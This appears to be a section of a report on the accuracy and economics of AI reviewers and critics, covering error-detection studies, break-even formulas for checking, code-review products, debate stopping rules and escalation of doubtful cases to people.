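Models do much better when the results of their choices can be measured. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, although the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

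*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar contrast in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. One possible reason is that a model can learn that it is wrong from an experiment, but not from a proposal. An AI critic's objection that a finding is unimportant therefore deserves less trust than its objection that a number is wrong.

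### From human papers to AI conclusions

Apart from TASTE, all these tests used work by people. Some of the skills that AI reviewers showed, such as catching arithmetic errors, should carry over to AI conclusions. Recall could still be lower, because an AI critic is more likely to share the author's misconceptions when the author is also a language model. Planting errors in human papers doesn't test this well, since the people who wrote them had different gaps in knowledge. But some errors in AI work may be easier to find, because an AI system can provide all its code and records, and AI reviewers read code more thoroughly than most people do.

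False-alarm figures carry over to AI output even less well, because a critic's precision depends on the share of conclusions that are wrong. Papers in *Nature*-family journals come from specialists and later passed peer review, and the share of wrong conclusions in an AI system's output may be much higher or lower than in those papers.

There is less direct evidence on AI-made work. Kong and colleagues collected difficult AI-written proofs, and GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed ones and 21% of the valid ones. In Song's test on AI-written code, tutorials and scripts, one review by GPT-5.4 found 43% of the planted errors. These figures fall within the range for human-written papers, but the tasks and errors differ too much to tell whether AI work is easier or harder to check.

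*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers that an AI research system wrote. During the work, an AI reviewer with access to the system's records gave the papers' verifiability 5 out of 5. Two other models later judged the finished papers without the records and gave average ratings of 4.3 (Gemini 4 Argon) and 2.8 (Muse Wonder). Lack of access to the records may explain part of the drop, but the first reviewer was also a different model and had read earlier drafts. The two later reviewers disagreed most about one paper. Gemini gave it 6 out of 10 and asked for minor revisions, while Muse Wonder gave it 4 and recommended rejection in one of its two reviews. Without a list of the paper's actual errors, readers can't tell from those scores which reviewer was right.

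## What checking costs and when it pays

A critic can catch many errors and still not be worth using, because running it costs money and reading its objections takes someone's time. A check pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C* + *F*,

where *p* is the chance that the conclusion is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, *C* is the cost of the check and *F* is the average cost of its false alarms.

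Whether a critic is worth using can change with the error rate alone. Suppose a critic catches 70% of errors and objects to 10% of sound conclusions, and each caught error saves ten hours while each false alarm wastes one. If 100 of 1,000 conclusions are wrong, the critic saves 700 hours and wastes 90. If only ten are wrong, it saves 70 hours and wastes 99, so it wouldn't be worth using even if running it were free.

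### Nine lookups against a ten-hour loss

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer follows this rule. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-drafted briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours.

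Nine lookups take 27 minutes and the loss is 600 minutes, so a full check pays if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs are wrong. A partial check can pay at a lower error rate. Lijo measured what the reviewer caught with a fixed number of lookups, using 25 faulty briefs each time. The last column follows from the break-even rule and compares each check with no check at all:

| Lookups | Minutes | Errors caught | Pays above an error rate of |
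|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 3 | 32% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 9 | 48% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 27 | 100% | 4.5% |

The first lookup is the most worthwhile, because the reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would. By these figures, one lookup is best when between 1.6% and 5.9% of briefs are wrong, and a full check is best above that.

Lijo told Sonnet 5.5 the true error rate in 120 reviews, and in 96% of them it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. It therefore switched from checking nothing to checking everything at roughly the right error rate, but overlooked the better option of a partial check. The loss was small, less than a minute per brief at 2% and about four minutes at 5%.

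Giving the reviewer a false error rate did much more damage. When Lijo said that 3% of briefs were wrong and the true rate was 30%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when the reviewer knew the true rate. With the false rate, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. A warning to treat the claimed rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the claim unverified and then checked nothing.

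Lijo tested only one model and told it what an error would cost, which real reviewers seldom know.

### How long to keep checking

Nine lookups covered a whole brief, but a reviewer could search a long proof or a large program for days. Lijo's mathematical model of this case assumes that, if there is an error, a steady search takes κ minutes on average to find it. If an error costs *c* minutes when it gets through and *R* minutes to repair, and the AI's error rate is *q*, then

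best checking time = κ × ln(*q* / *q*₀), where *q*₀ = κ / (*c* − *R*).

Checking isn't worthwhile if the AI's error rate is below *q*₀, which is 0.85% when κ = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10. With these values, the reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on each conclusion if the error rate is 30%, 12 minutes if it is 10%, and less than a minute if it is 1%.

In all three cases, 0.85% of the conclusions still contain an error after the check, because the reviewer stops when another minute of searching is no longer worth its cost. A more accurate AI therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the final work until the AI's error rate falls below that threshold. Making errors easier to find improves the final work because it reduces κ, which lowers the threshold. The assistant for default judgments did something like this by highlighting its sources, and also cut the time per requirement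 by about a quarter.

Trusting an AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little. In the same example, suppose the AI is wrong more than 8.5% of the time. A reviewer who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does loses about 34 minutes per conclusion, including losses from the extra errors, while one who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses about seven minutes.

Someone has to check many conclusions before they can justify skipping the check. After *n* conclusions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so showing that it is below 4.5% takes about 67 clean conclusions. Claude Haiku 5.5 made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so at the stated costs nobody needed to review them, though many of the briefs drew on the same filings and were not fully independent tests. When Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 20 of them, it looked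 up every line and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet 5.5 write the briefs alone.

Review also limits how much time an AI can save. In OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review an AI's version. Someone who reviews everything can therefore work at most 3.7 times as fast as someone who does the task by hand, even if the AI is instant and never wrong.

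### The price of finding an error in a paper

Running the AI is often the cheapest part of a check. Litvak recorded what each system cost in the test on human-written psychology papers, which had ten papers with ten planted errors each:

| System, cheapest per error first | Cost per error found | Cost per paper | Comments per error found | Errors found, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1 cents | 0.4 cents | 5.6 | 36 |
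| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 cents | 3 cents | 4.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 2.2 cents | 13 cents | 7.0 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0 cents | 18 cents | 5.9 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 cents | 25 cents | 5.3 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 4.2 cents | 30 cents | 7.2 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 4.5 cents | 30 cents | 10.7 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 5.7 cents | 32 cents | 5.0 | 56 |
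| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.7 cents | 40 cents | 4.4 | 52 |
| Refine.ink | about $8.77 | about $50 | 5.4 | 57 |
| Reviewer3 | – | subscription | 4.2 | 30 |

Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial paper-review tools. Refine.ink cost about 200 times as much per error as GPT-5.5, though it found errors that GPT-5.5 missed. The general-purpose models found 91 errors in total, and adding both commercial tools raised that to 93. Even if Refine.ink found both extra errors, they would have cost about $250 each. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the benefit of pooling results came from using different models.

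The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. Litvak's first set of errors had been too easy, so for the second set Litvak also deleted information that a careful reader would ask for. In one paper, the deleted text included the details of preregistration (a public plan of the study made in advance) and the authors' statement that they had reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only those that worked, but no system flagged the omission.

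Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find 71 planted errors, and the cost of four cents per error doesn't include the time of the person who has to read all the comments.

### Code reviewers in everyday use

Companies that build AI reviewers for programmers have to take reading time into account. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. They accepted lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because programmers bypass a tool that is slow or often wrong. They want the reviewer to make comments with a high value of

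P(correct) × loss avoided − cost of verifying − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A review comment is worth making if it is expected to save more time than it takes up. Suppose a programmer needs 15 minutes to verify a comment and loses another 30 if it is a false alarm. A comment about a bug that would waste two hours is worth making if it has more than a 30% chance of being right. A comment about a spelling mistake that would waste five minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because verifying it takes longer.

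Verifying an AI critic's comment can take a long time. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz described several occasions when a comment from Codex seemed wrong and turned out to be right only after an hour of investigation.

When OpenAI uses automatic checks to train models that write code, it accepts more false alarms in order to catch more mistakes, because no programmer has to read the checks' objections.

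Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. Its recall also fell faster on AI-written code when it had less computing power. The same model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss some of its own mistakes, but the difference could also come from the kinds of work people give Codex.

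Anthropic announced a more expensive reviewer in March 2026, in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and the system then tries to verify each one and ranks those that remain by severity. A review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. After Anthropic began using it on its own code, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

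The price was the same in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation. Customers who have the system review every update to a pull request pay each time, so five updates could cost $75 to $125. In November, Anthropic charged $5 to $25 for a similar review that programmers start themselves and that takes 5 to 15 minutes. GitHub's reviewer is harder to budget for. According to *How model pricing works*, customers pay for both the model and the computing time, but GitHub doesn't disclose which model the reviewer uses.

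### The bugs that company figures leave out

None of these company figures measures how many bugs the reviewers missed, and a reviewer with 99% precision could still miss most of them. The figure for incorrect findings is also uncertain, because a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it incorrect.

To measure recall, researchers need code with known bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 bugs in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI reviewers examine those pull requests. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. The best systems tested, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third.

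Newer models do much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of these before the code became part of the project, and people found the rest later. In its five most important comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs, including 64.2% of those the original reviewers had missed. Together, the original reviewers and Claude Opus 5 caught 82.1%. A review by the model cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes.

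These figures are probably too high for many companies. On two large private code collections, performance fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the rest of the project. The changes in the public set date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote many of them. The set also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms.

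A company that knows a review's recall can apply the break-even rule. Suppose a programmer's hour costs $100 and a bug that gets through costs $1,000. At 71.9% recall, a $2.97 review would break even if 0.4% of changes contained a bug and reading the comments took no time. If a programmer spends half an hour checking the five comments, the cost rises to about $53 and the threshold to 7.4%. A $20 review with the same recall and reading time would raise the threshold only to 9.7%, because the programmer's time makes up most of the cost in both cases.

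Spending more on the AI isn't always the best way to raise recall. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved performance by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. Telling a single agent to explore more widely and then rank its findings improved performance by up to 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost.

### Stopping a debate early

A debate between models can continue after it stops being useful. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a system for deciding which of two AI answers is better. An advocate argues for each answer, a judge scores their arguments after every round, and a panel of model jurors reads the transcript and votes. The debate ends when the gap between the scores stops changing, or after a set number of rounds or tokens.

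Of 1,200 debates, 58% ended by the second round, and the system used 40% fewer tokens than if every debate had run for five rounds. Forcing debates to continue after the scores had settled changed only 6% of verdicts, and not all of those changes were necessarily corrections.

They also tested a version with a single round and three advocates for each answer. Accuracy here means agreement with human judgements:

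| Method | Accuracy | Cost per verdict | Cost of each additional correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no debate | 72.5% | $0.09 | – |
| One round, three advocates per answer | 85.1% | $0.31 | $1.75 |
| Several rounds, one advocate per answer | 86.3% | $0.47 | $13 |

The last column compares each method with the one above it. The 1.2-point gain from several rounds is small and could be due to chance. Much of the gain over one judge came from the panel, since going from one juror to five raised accuracy by 8.8 points in a separate comparison. The tests used GPT-4-Turbo, which is now old, and were about which answer people preferred, not whether an answer contained an error. The stopping rule could still help in adversarial review, but a new fault found in a late round would be a reason to continue.

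### Sending only doubtful cases to people

People's time goes further if models settle the easy cases. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tried this on the same kind of task, choosing the better of two AI answers:

1. A cheap model makes a choice, and the system estimates how confident it is.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, the system accepts the choice. Otherwise it asks a stronger model, which has its own threshold.
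3. If no model is confident enough, the system leaves the case undecided, and a person can take over.

The system can estimate confidence by asking a model the same question several times, each time with different examples of human preferences. If the model's choices vary, confidence is low. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds for accepting a choice using about 500 cases that people had already judged. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it for as long as they could be 90% confident that the accepted choices would agree with people often enough.

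The table shows results on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. The costs are for one call to each model and don't include any human time:

| Method | Cases decided | Agreement with people | Cost compared with GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Target of 80% agreement | 77.6% | 80.2% | 21.5% |
| Target of 80%, without GPT-4 | 68.3% | 80.3% | 12.6% |
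| Target of 85% agreement | 60.9% | 85.2% | 65.5% |

A higher target leaves more work for people, who would have to decide roughly 22% of cases at the 80% target and 39% at the 85% target. Asking each model five times reduced the 39% to 37%, but cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4 once per case. The undecided cases were also harder for people. In a separate analysis, people agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on these cases and 90.2% on the rest, so one person's ruling on an undecided case may not be enough.

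The method guarantees agreement with people, not correctness, and only for cases that resemble the 500 used to set the thresholds. A company that uses it to check facts would need 500 cases with known answers. The company should also measure the models' confidence before they read one another's answers, because agreement after discussion poorly predicts which cases need human review.

A different problem, common in research, is that an AI produces many candidate solutions and few are right. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a filter that rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping the share of right ones it rejects below a set limit. If ten of 1,000 solutions were right, a filter that rejected 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones would leave experts 108 to read, including nine of the ten right ones. Their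 system looks for possible errors and then checks each one repeatedly. It helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a field of mathematics, and experts confirmed the results.

### What expert review costs

Journals and conferences seldom pay reviewers, which hides the cost of expert review. Reviewers spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, according to an estimate cited in *The second half of harness design* (2026). For the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) assumes three reviews per paper at two hours each. That comes to 184,254 hours, or 92 years of full-time work. At an assumed $100 an hour, reviewing one paper would cost $600.

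*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes having experts sort short summaries first and give full reviews only to the best 30% of submissions. If sorting one summary takes six minutes, this would take an estimated 3.4 hours per paper instead of six hours. If sorting takes twelve minutes, the estimate rises to 5.0 hours, which removes most of the saving.

Checking an AI's objections is expensive too. The scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, which is about 9.5 minutes per criticism, or $16 at the same hourly rate. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments on each paper in Litvak's test. An expert who spent 9.5 minutes on each comment would need about eight hours and cost roughly $810, to check a review that cost 30 cents to produce. Many comments would take less time, but even at one minute each the expert would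 cost $85.

The cost falls if the AI also gathers the evidence for each objection. In a test of *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks a paper's claims and can run its code, people reviewed 36 papers with and without help:

| Method | Time per paper | Issues found | Minutes per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 95.6 minutes | 5.6 | 17.1 |
| Person with Codex | 33.7 minutes | 7.1 | 4.7 |
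| Person with FactReview | 24.8 minutes | 9.4 | 2.6 |

At $100 an hour, a reviewer working alone costs about $28 per issue found. With FactReview, the cost is about $5 per issue, after counting the $3.20 spent on AI for each paper. The AI reports were ready before timing began, so waiting for them would add to the total time but not necessarily to the reviewer's work.

Some conclusions can't be checked by reading, and repeating an experiment costs far more than reviewing a paper. *The second half of harness design* cites a project that set out to replicate 193 experiments in cancer biology, at an average of $52,574 and 197 weeks per paper. If a finding had a 20% chance of being wrong and replication were certain to reveal the error, replicating it at that average cost would be worthwhile only if acting on the wrong finding would cost more than about $263,000.
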